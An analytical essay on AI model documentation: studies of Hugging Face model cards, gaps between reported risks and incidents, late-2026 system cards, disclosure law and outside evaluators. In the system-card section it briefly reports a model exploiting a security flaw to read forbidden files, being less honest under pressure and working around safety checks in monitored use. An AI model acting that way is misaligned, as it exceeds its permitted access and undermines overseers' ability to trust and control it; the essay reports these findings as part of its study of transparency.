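The high figure for 2026 covers only the most popular models, so it does not show that developers have improved. Chae and colleagues also relied on keywords. They found words related to information security on 288 cards, to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on 256, and to harmful bias on 183. A keyword count cannot distinguish a card that reports a test for dangerous chemistry advice from one that mentions the subject in passing. Chae and colleagues observe that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a statement that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail.

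The 2024 figures may also be out of date. Rao and colleagues counted 765,973 model repositories on the site in July of that year. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.1 million by October 2025.

### Specific and empty statements

Even developers who write about ethics mostly do so in general terms. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) started with 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. They used keywords to find the ones that discussed ethics, kept one document from each group with nearly identical ethics text, and read the remaining 265.

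About half of the 265 documents described risks in the model's behaviour, such as biased or offensive output. Of these, 75.3% only mentioned the risks briefly, 18.5% gave examples and 6.2% reported test results. The most common kind of statement about bias did not specify who the model was biased against.

Some of the documents also advised downstream developers, and Gao and colleagues judged that 34.7% of these gave advice that someone could act on. One was the card for CTRL, a language model from the software company Salesforce. It recommends screening the model's inputs and outputs, and describes a check to "prohibit the insertion into the model of certain negative inputs". A downstream developer could build a similar filter, but would have to work out which inputs count as negative.

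Gao and colleagues contrast this with the card for the language model StableBeluga-13B, in which Stability AI tells developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". This is sensible advice for any model, but it doesn't help the legal chatbot's developer decide what to test. She would learn more from an admission that nobody had tested the model on legal questions.

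The best cards describe specific risks briefly. The card for albert-base-v2, a language model, includes a few lines of code showing how its predictions differ for men and women. The card for a program that detects toxic comments has a table of its performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. A buyer could use that table to decide whether the program was good enough for a particular forum.

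Twenty-one documents shared a sentence that begins "Significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models" and refers readers to academic papers. The sentence is true, but it describes a field of research, not the model. Gao and colleagues found these copies after removing documents with nearly identical ethics text, so copying was more common in the original collection.

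These results come from relatively good documentation, because the researchers chose popular projects and excluded documents that did not discuss ethics. They did not test the models, so they could not tell whether a specific statement was also correct.

Puhlfürß and colleagues compared cards with a much more demanding standard, a list of 43 ethical requirements they compiled from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three studies of model cards, and cards themselves. They checked five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards covered 13 of the requirements between them, and the trending cards covered 11.

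All ten cards had information about the quality of training data or test results. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones included some assessment of risks, mostly in little detail. Only the CTRL card reported an audit. None explained how someone could challenge a harmful output or get redress.

The totals are low partly because of the standard. Even a card that followed Mitchell and colleagues' original template in full would cover only 20 of the 43 requirements. Some requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, are also easier for the company that runs a chatbot to meet than for the developer of the underlying model. Ten cards are too few to represent the whole site. The comparison is better evidence of which subjects developers leave out than of how many cards are inadequate.

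### Which risks developers mention

Rao and colleagues also examined what the filled-in sections contained. There were too many to read manually, so they used GPT-4o to extract the risks.

1. They kept one card for each distinct risk text, choosing the most downloaded, which left 2,672 cards.
2. GPT-4o decided whether each section discussed risks and rewrote every risk as a short phrase beginning with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages".
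3. Software removed phrases that were nearly the same in wording and meaning, leaving 3,588.
4. GPT-4o sorted each risk into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It did this three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice.
5. Two researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks.

The researchers checked several of these steps. GPT-4o's extraction matched that of human readers on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. Its sorting matched theirs on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and on 83% of the risks that the MIT team had already sorted by hand. Because the first sorting check covered only 50 risks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 92%.

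When the researchers later reviewed the whole catalogue, they found that fewer than 1% of the risks were in the wrong category. This error rate is much lower than the earlier checks would suggest, perhaps because many risks fit more than one category and a reviewer will accept any reasonable label. The checks are good enough to support conclusions about large differences between categories but not small ones.

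Some entries in the catalogue are precise, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens (the short pieces a model splits text into). Others, such as "makes mistakes", are close to meaningless. The entry "outputs realistic faces", for a model that generates video, describes what the model does but not who might be harmed. A developer following the advice to name the people harmed could have written that fraudsters might use the model to impersonate someone's relative and ask for money.

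Rao and colleagues then compared the risks developers reported with the MIT repository, which at the time had 967 risks from researchers' lists, and the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents by January 2025. GPT-4o sorted the incidents into the same seven domains.

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, including the row below | 27% |
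| System failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction, including overreliance | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use has the largest relative gap between how often developers mention a risk and how often it appears in incidents. Most malicious-use incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as the use of fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Researchers wrote about malicious use four times as often as developers did, but still less often than it appeared in the incidents.

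It is not quite clear whether the developers' percentages include copied risks. Rao and colleagues write that they used all 37,401 mentions of risks, including copies, for this comparison. But the percentages match the ones they report for the 2,863 distinct risks, which would be surprising if copies were included, given how many there were. If copies counted, a warning that appeared on a thousand cards would be counted a thousand times.

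### Whether news reports are a fair yardstick

The harms in the incident database happened, which gives it a great advantage over any list of predictions. However, contributors build it from media reports, so it contains the harms that journalists noticed and thought worth covering. Journalists cover fake videos of politicians, but they wouldn't cover the electricity customer's expensive loan, and she may never find out that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

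Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the incidents reflect what makes the news, but they apply this point unevenly. Researchers wrote about socioeconomic and environmental harm far more often than it appeared in the incidents, and the paper calls this forward-looking because such harms are slow, hard to trace and rarely reported. Developers wrote less about malicious use than the incidents would suggest, and the paper calls this a blind spot. But small errors in a model's output rarely make the news either, so developers, like researchers, may be right to warn about some harms more often than journalists report them.

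The cards and the incidents also concern different systems. The database covers all kinds of AI, including warehouse robots and image search, while most models on Hugging Face process text. Many of these models also have a narrow purpose, so their developers have little reason to write about fake videos. There is some evidence that developers mention misuse more when their model makes it easier. Models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, account for about 2% of the risks in the catalogue but 14% of the malicious uses.

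Counting mentions can also understate how many developers considered a risk. If a card lists nine forms of bias and one form of misuse, misuse makes up only 10% of its mentions, although the developer clearly thought of it. Gao and colleagues counted documents instead and found that 21% discussed malicious use or misuse. Their sample was better documented than most, so this figure does not correct the 4%, but it shows how much the result depends on whether mentions or documents are counted.

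The gap is still too large to dismiss. Researchers' lists, which do not depend on the news in the same way, also give much more attention to malicious use than developers do. The incidents are good evidence that fraud is common enough to belong on the card of any model that can imitate a face or a voice, but not that 22% of all the risks on model cards should concern malicious use. A fairer test would compare, for example, the cards of voice-cloning models with incidents that involved cloned voices.

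### Why so many risk sections are empty or copied

Researchers have proposed four main causes: the template, text inherited from a parent model, lack of time and lack of reward. The evidence is most direct for the template, since Rao and colleagues found its text unchanged on 52,983 cards. But this does not show that developers would have written something better without it. Some might have published a card with no risk section, which would at least have been less misleading.

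Rao and colleagues found that copying was very common among filled-in risk sections but declined between 2022 and 2024. Only 322 of the 4,179 sections from 2022 were distinct, so about 92% repeated another card. By 2024, 2,672 of 9,668 were distinct, so about 72% were repeats. The number of untouched templates soared over the same period. Rao and colleagues speculate that the share of cards with risk sections fell because more developers now fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data, and reuse the original model's text. Developers often fine-tune, so such reuse is plausible, but the decline in copying does not fit this explanation well.

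These studies did not trace copied risk text back to parent models, so it is also unclear how much of it came from the parent models' cards. Some of this copying may be reasonable. A developer who fine-tunes a general model for legal advice can truthfully repeat the original card's warning about gender bias if the bias remains. If she does not adapt the text, it becomes boilerplate, because the original card will not cover risks specific to legal advice, such as misstating an eviction deadline.

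Information can also be lost when developers adapt a model. Xu and colleagues traced 133,812 models descended from 1,916 models whose licences restrict unethical uses. The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 rounds of adaptation, so on the fitted curve only about 35% still had them after two rounds. Like these licence terms, risk sections usually carry over only if each new developer restates them. A downstream developer can therefore find a card that contains many warnings about a different model but omits a restriction the original developer imposed.

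The evidence about lack of time is indirect. Individuals had published about 88% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, and larger teams were more likely to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues also cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card to complete. Hugging Face's guidance divides the work among developers, managers and experts on social effects, but in a small project one person may fill all three roles.

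A Hugging Face employee who wrote 42 model cards for Liang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes per card. But a developer who wants to report how often her model gets eviction deadlines wrong must first measure this, which could take days. None of the studies measured how much time developers had or asked whether they would have used extra time to investigate harm.

More evidence supports lack of reward as an explanation, although most of it is correlational. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking based on six tests of subjects such as school science and mathematics. An increase in accuracy of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread, was associated with 53.4% lower odds that a model had risk information, after adjustment for model size, team size and other factors.

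Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 53.4% fall in the odds is different from a fall of 53.4 percentage points. Overall, 8.7% of the leaderboard models had risk information, which corresponds to odds of about 0.095. Cutting those odds by 53.4% gives about 0.044, or a chance of 4.3%. A model with an average chance of having risk information would therefore have about half that chance if it scored one standard deviation higher.

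This fits the idea that competition makes developers focus on scores, since describing harms could not raise a model's place on the leaderboard. Models from companies were also less likely to have risk information than otherwise similar models, so a lack of resources is a less convincing explanation. But only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk information, and the analysis had 24 explanatory variables, so the estimates could change a lot with a few more models. In the larger sample of 7,092 models, companies did not differ significantly from other developers.

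Testing itself does not seem to discourage developers from writing about risk. In the larger sample, the odds of having risk information were about 2.5 times as high for models whose developers reported test results, perhaps because conscientious developers do both. The more likely deterrent is a contest that rewards only one kind of result.

Developers do not seem to need good risk documentation to attract users. Among the 500 models Chae and colleagues examined, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. All 500 models were popular, so this result is consistent with the finding that the top 100 cards in 2022 were fuller than average. The number of keywords depended much more on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while cards for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained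 few. Company habits and house templates may therefore shape cards more than reader demand does. Keyword counts can miss risks that a company describes elsewhere, such as in a system card.

Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may treat model cards as marketing, which would explain why the cards they read focused on capabilities. They inferred this from the text of the cards and did not interview the developers. Chakraborti and colleagues raise the possibility that developers fear losing users if they disclose too much.

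Liang and colleagues ran the only experiment in this group of studies that bears on reward. They picked 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, added detailed cards averaging about 600 words, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. A further 92 similar models received no new card. The estimated effect was

effect = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one.

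Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic to the site.

The researchers added the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards, so there was no sign of a benefit. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly.

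Liang and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the increase in the second batch.

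Even if the increase in downloads was real, it might not encourage anyone to write about harm. The employee added whole cards, so people may have downloaded the models because the new cards made them easier to use. To find out whether frank risk information attracts or deters users, researchers would have to compare two groups of similar models whose cards differ only in the risk section, with specific risks in one group and the default template in the other.

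## What companies keep internal and what they publish

A company whose public risk section has little detail may know much more than it publishes. Employees use internal records to fix problems and to check later why the company made a decision.

The internal record should let someone who joins the team a year after launch work out how the team handled each harm. It should include the test results, even the bad ones, and name the person responsible for a fix. It should also show who objected, which fixes the team rejected, and who made the final decision and why. Mitchell and colleagues' model card template has no field for dissent or rejected fixes, so a developer could fill in every field and still omit both.

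### One harm on its way to publication

Suppose the company behind the legal chatbot tests it on 1,000 questions about the deadline for appealing against an eviction, half in standard English and half in dialect. The chatbot gets 6 of the standard English questions wrong (1.2%) and 25 of the dialect questions wrong (5%). The entries below are invented.

| What the record needs | Internal entry | Public document |
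|---|---|---|
| Test results | 31 of 1,000 answers wrong: 1.2% in standard English, 5% in dialect | "The chatbot may sometimes give inaccurate information." |
| Owner | The head of testing will repeat the test by 1 March | Nothing |
| Dissent | Our housing lawyer wants the chatbot to refuse all questions about deadlines | Nothing |
| Rejected fix | Give the court's phone number instead of an answer. In a trial, one user in five left the chat without calling | Nothing |
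| Decision and grounds | Launch with a warning, because 97% of answers are right and most tenants have nobody else to ask | "Please check important information." |

A published warning can become vague without anyone lying. The engineer's first draft gives separate error rates for standard English and dialect. A lawyer removes the split because a tenant could quote it in a discrimination claim. The product manager changes "3.1%" to "sometimes" because the figure will be out of date after the next update. Then the communications department replaces "eviction deadlines" with "information" so that one warning covers the whole product.

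The final sentence is true but useless to a charity deciding whether to send tenants to the chatbot, because the charity cannot learn from it that people who write in dialect are about four times as likely to get a wrong date.

The charity doesn't need the whole internal record either. It has no use for the name of the head of testing, and staff might stop objecting to launches if they expected the company to publish their objections. Two sentences would be enough: "In our tests, 5% of answers to questions in dialect gave the wrong deadline, compared with 1.2% in standard English. We considered blocking these questions but decided to answer them with a warning."

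### System cards in late 2026

The largest AI companies publish long reports on their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is 210 pages long. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newer card, lists the same main sections in the same order.

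OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) begins its assessment of the most catastrophic risks on page 71, while the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) places it near the front.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page offers "simple, structured overviews" of each model. Google's separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages on severe risks.

Comparing these documents with Weidinger and colleagues' list of 21 risks gives a rough idea of what the documents cover. The table lists a risk only if the document has a section of tests on it. The table covers the first ten sections of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and the first 92 pages of Google's safety report.

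| Area and number of risks | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (4) | Stereotypes; worse performance in some languages | None | None |
| Information hazards (3) | None | None | None |
| Misinformation harms (3) | False statements; bad medical advice | False statements; bad medical advice | None |
| Malicious uses (4) | Disinformation; cyberattacks and weapons | Cyberattacks and weapons | Targeted manipulation; cyberattacks and weapons |
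| Human-computer interaction harms (3) | None | None | None |
| Automation, access and environmental harms (4) | None | None | None |

By this count, Anthropic has test sections on six of the 21 risks, OpenAI on three and Google on two. Fourteen risks, including leaks of private information, energy use and effects on jobs, have no section in any of the three documents. Anthropic's card includes six benchmarks of professional work, such as office and legal tasks, but these measure how well the model does the work, not how it affects workers.

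The count does not include every mention of a risk. OpenAI reports in its short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles requests for help with fraud more safely than an earlier model. Anthropic notes in its introduction that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Anthropic's general tests of harmful requests probably cover several more of the risks, such as hate speech. Some matches are also debatable. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both test conversations about mental health, which is close to the risk of relying too much on a chatbot but not the same.

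Some of the gaps are defensible. Google may cover bias in its separate model card, and a report on one model is poorly suited to covering effects on jobs, which come from the whole industry. The cards also cover many harms that the 2021 list lacks, such as models that evade monitoring or break out of the restricted environments where companies test them. Anthropic gives 49 pages to its assessment of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), 27 to the model's welfare and about seven to bias and integrity.

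System cards contain many unflattering results, which suggests that they are not only marketing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also reports that the model was less honest under pressure and that, during outside testing, it exploited a security flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach.

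Companies often disclose less about the reasons for a decision than about the decision itself. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It refers readers to a separate risk report for the full reasoning, but the public version of that report is redacted.

The card's summary also says that during use inside the company, the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). It does not say how many completions were monitored. If Anthropic monitored 10 million, there could have been almost 1,000 such cases. Staff who can look up the total can interpret the percentage much better than readers of the summary can.

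The companies seem to have different readers in mind. Google DeepMind hoped that the information about training data and intended uses in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) would help developers build responsible products. Anthropic's card connects its tests to the company's compliance framework for European and Californian law, so regulators are probably among its intended readers. The card's four-page summary still uses terms such as "helpful-only variant", meaning a version of the model without safeguards.

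Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card at length, skips much of the text. He writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that many things have to be in the card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. A company can therefore have good reason to publish a passage that hardly anyone needs to read, because it may later have to prove that it disclosed a risk.

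Companies also correct system cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, lists changes made two days later, including corrections to chart labels that named the wrong version of the model. OpenAI made a more important change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Anyone who read only the original version missed that warning. Both companies at least published a change log, so a careful reader can find out what is new.

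### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The three companies are not typical of the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main model and its effects. A foundation model is a general model that others can adapt to many uses. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

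When the score fell from 58 to 40, the researchers had added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They had also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The fall therefore does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they used to publish. A fairer comparison would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

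Scores also depend partly on whether a company submits its own report, because it can point to facts that outsiders might miss. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and IBM, submitted their own reports, while the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The models in this edition, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are several generations older than those in the late 2026 cards.

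The index measures whether information is available, so a company could in principle get full marks for a document its customers cannot follow.

### Why companies leave things out

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for keeping information internal. A description of the training data or a new training method could help a competitor build a similar model. This is a much weaker reason to withhold information about harms, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a chatbot from its error rate on eviction deadlines. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose than a company whose main product is the leading model.

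Lawyers worry that publishing a known risk creates liability. If the legal chatbot's company publishes the 5% error rate, a tenant who loses her home can use it as evidence that the company knew. But a court may order the company to hand over its internal record, and the figure would then look worse because the public warning left it out. A specific warning might even help the company's defence, because it gave users a chance to protect themselves. The effect depends on the country and the kind of claim. The more worrying possibility is that a company avoids the problem by never running the test, which leaves it with no internal record of the error rate either.

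Security is a good reason to withhold some details. If a company published the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, people would copy it. Critics can reply that readers mostly need to know how often such attempts succeed and how hard the testers tried, and that a company can report both without the wording. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a way around Fable 5.1's safeguards in its most severe category, and the model's card has separate sections on internal and external attempts to break them. Security doesn't justify withholding findings about most everyday harms, because attackers gain nothing from learning, for example, that a chatbot makes more mistakes in dialect.

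The last common reason is length. A 210-page card is already too long for most people, and adding every objection and rejected fix would make it even longer. Companies can publish a short overview that refers readers to the full card, as OpenAI does, but then somebody has to choose what goes into the overview. If the dialect figures appear only on page 140 of the full card, the charity will probably never see them.

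Sometimes the company has nothing to withhold because nobody knows the answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms such as Hugging Face. Earlier research had mostly found that developers knew what to document but lacked time, clear guidelines or support from managers. These developers had more basic doubts, which the researchers sort into three kinds:

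- what belongs in the documentation, including whether the norms of responsible AI even apply to models that people share freely;
- how to measure the model's properties, since benchmarks and impact assessments often fail to capture what a generative model can do or which risks it brings;
- who should document bias, intended uses and risks that depend on the setting, when one organisation trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use.

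A harm can go undocumented even when everyone acts in good faith. The original developer may assume that the company adapting the model will test it for bias, while that company assumes the original developer already has. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some adapted models were 21 times as likely as the originals to produce toxic text, so the original test results may not apply to an adapted model.

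Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of doubt exist but not how common they are. A company like Anthropic, which employs teams of testers, has less excuse for such doubt. Yet Anthropic called one result on influence campaigns inconclusive, because the test used simulated people as targets and no longer distinguished well between models. The company disclosed this uncertainty with the result, which is more useful to readers than leaving the test out.

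When a company withholds something, it could at least tell readers so in a short note, such as "we tested this but are withholding the results for security reasons".

### Who must receive what by law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare different information for different recipients. The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model. Companies that build the model into their products get documentation that should give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request more detailed technical documentation, including the reasons for key design choices. They must keep trade secrets confidential.

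These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act lets the Commission fine developers for breaches from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide documentation to authorities and downstream developers unless their models pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Many of the models on Hugging Face with empty risk sections are therefore exempt from both duties.

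The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Its Model Documentation Form covers the model's intended uses, design, training data, computing power and energy use, and shows which of downstream developers, the AI Office and national authorities each item is for. Signatories must normally answer a downstream developer's request for further information within 14 days. The code only encourages them to consider publishing what is on the form.

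The form has no field for listing people the model could harm. If the company behind the legal chatbot built it on another company's model, that company could learn from the form which uses the model's developer intended, but probably not how often the model gets legal deadlines wrong. None of the three documents in the table has a section on energy use, but the form requires the developer to record it for the authorities.

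Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the code's safety chapter must also send the AI Office a full safety report. They publish a summary only if doing so is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. These are also the four main risk headings in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon.

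California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of outside evaluators in that assessment.

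| Recipient | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content, and sometimes a summary of the safety report | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| Downstream developers | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | Nothing beyond the public documents |
| Authorities | Technical documentation on request; for models with systemic risk, serious incidents and a full safety report | Critical safety incidents and regular summaries of catastrophic risks from use inside the company |

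SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without undermining that protection, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise because readers can at least see that something is missing.

Neither law does much to protect the tenant. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so thousands of tenants each missing a deadline would not count. The laws may help explain why weapons and cyberattacks get so much more space in the public cards than privacy and overreliance, although companies were testing for catastrophic risks before either law took effect.

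Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, assessed how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* concludes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot create public trust on its own. Companies may be franker with a regulator that keeps their disclosures confidential, but outside readers such as charities cannot use a report that only the EU's AI Office has read.

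### Outsiders with access to internal material

Some companies now let outside experts see part of the internal record. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and whether this ability makes them dangerous. Anthropic compared the arrangement to having bank examiners work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

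OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

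| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's control over the text | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

The details of these terms matter. A redaction might remove only a customer's name, which is harmless, or it might remove an error rate, which could change the conclusion. A two-week delay could mean that a critical report comes out after customers have started to use the model.

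Findings from METR reach the public. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to METR's assessment of how AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, which came out on 5 November, four days before the two models.

Access of this kind can reveal omissions that readers can't detect from the public text, however well it is written. A reader of the legal chatbot's published warning can't tell that the company had separate figures for dialect, or that its housing lawyer objected. An assessor with an employee's access could find both, interview the lawyer, and report that the warning leaves out the most important result. The possibility of being caught may also make the company write a better warning.

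But the outside assessors, unlike ordinary readers, have read the internal record, can ask staff what a phrase means, and are experts in AI. Their agreement that a system card is accurate is evidence about the company's honesty, but other readers could still misunderstand the card. For example, METR could confirm that Anthropic had good grounds for rating a catastrophic risk as "low". A hospital manager who sees the word "low" might still conclude that the model is safe for giving medical advice, which the rating doesn't cover.

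## What readers understand and what they need

The only way to find out how readers such as the hospital manager understand a document is to give it to them and see what they do with it. Some researchers have done that. Others have asked readers for their opinions of the documents, which is easier but can't reveal misunderstandings the readers haven't noticed.

### Emails written from a card or a report

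In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short document helps people argue for or against an AI system. Their card has a bar showing the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act, a table that pairs risks with remedies and marks who is affected, and details of the data, the models and where to complain. They compared it with an impact assessment report that had the same content in fuller prose.

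The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant used the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in a supermarket car park.

After reading, each participant wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the company that used the system, either to thank the company or to ask it to remove the system.

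| Group | Average time with report | Average time with card | Email score with report (out of 5) | Email score with card (out of 5) | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| Members of the public | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. Members of the public who had the card scored higher on average than compliance experts who had the report. The public also reported the largest difference in ease of use, rating the card 63 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and the report 49.

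Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, and their scores agreed 85% of the time. They considered whether each email described the system's real use, made a clear recommendation, identified risks, mentioned remedies and was easy to follow. An email that could have been about any AI system got a 1. A score of 3 required at least two risks and two remedies, and a 4 required more than two of each. One writer whose email got a 5 argued that "latest security patches" were not enough to protect face data, and that a rogue employee could misuse the data even with safeguards in place.

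The scoring favors the card, which lists risks and remedies side by side, so a participant could earn much of the credit by copying a few rows into an email. That layout helps a shopper write a useful complaint, but a high score is weaker evidence that she understood what she copied. The raters looked for a basic grasp of the system's purpose, but none of the five criteria covered whether the email reported the document's contents correctly.

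The researchers also seem to have applied the scale generously. In their example of an email that earned a 4, the writer mentions two remedies, physical shields around the cameras and shorter storage of data, but objects that they would cost money and not help much. The researchers explained the score by saying that the email offered more than two remedies. Both raters were also on the team that made the card, so they may have recognised its phrases even though nobody told them which emails came from it.

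None of this is likely to account for a difference of more than a point on a five-point scale. It is less clear whether the result applies to language models, since neither system was one. A checkout that recognises faces does one job in one place, so a single card can list its main risks. People can ask the legal chatbot about anything from evictions to divorce, and a card of the same length would have to leave out most of those uses.

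The "full report" was also short by the standards of AI companies. Compliance experts read it and wrote their email in under ten minutes on average, which nobody could do with Anthropic's 210-page system card. A summary of such a card might save much more time than this one did, but it would also have to leave out more.

Not all readers preferred the shorter card to the full report. People who advised against a system were less likely than those who recommended one to prefer the card, perhaps because an objection needs more supporting detail. One compliance expert preferred the report because its fuller account of risks and remedies allowed a thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues do not propose replacing reports with cards, and their card includes a code that readers can scan to open the full report.

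### Short cards and trust

Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023), which tested shorter and longer model cards on people without expertise in AI. Readers found the longer cards less understandable, but the short one slightly lowered their trust in the AI. A developer in the email study similarly found the card a little simple and suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

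A short card leaves things out, so some suspicion is reasonable, and designers would be mistaken to treat the lower trust as a defect to fix. Suppose the legal chatbot's company publishes two versions of its card. One is a single page that gives the 5% error rate for questions in dialect, and the other is a forty-page document that mentions it on page 31. If readers trust the company more after leafing through the long version, they are rewarding it for looking thorough.

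Trust, reading speed and preference are also different from comprehension. A charity worker deciding whether to send tenants to the chatbot might prefer the one-page card to a long report, finish it in a minute and trust the company more for publishing the error rate. She could still wrongly conclude from the 5% error rate that one tenant in twenty will lose an appeal. That figure is the share of deadline questions asked in dialect that the chatbot answers wrongly, and a tenant who checks the date with the court is not harmed by a wrong answer.

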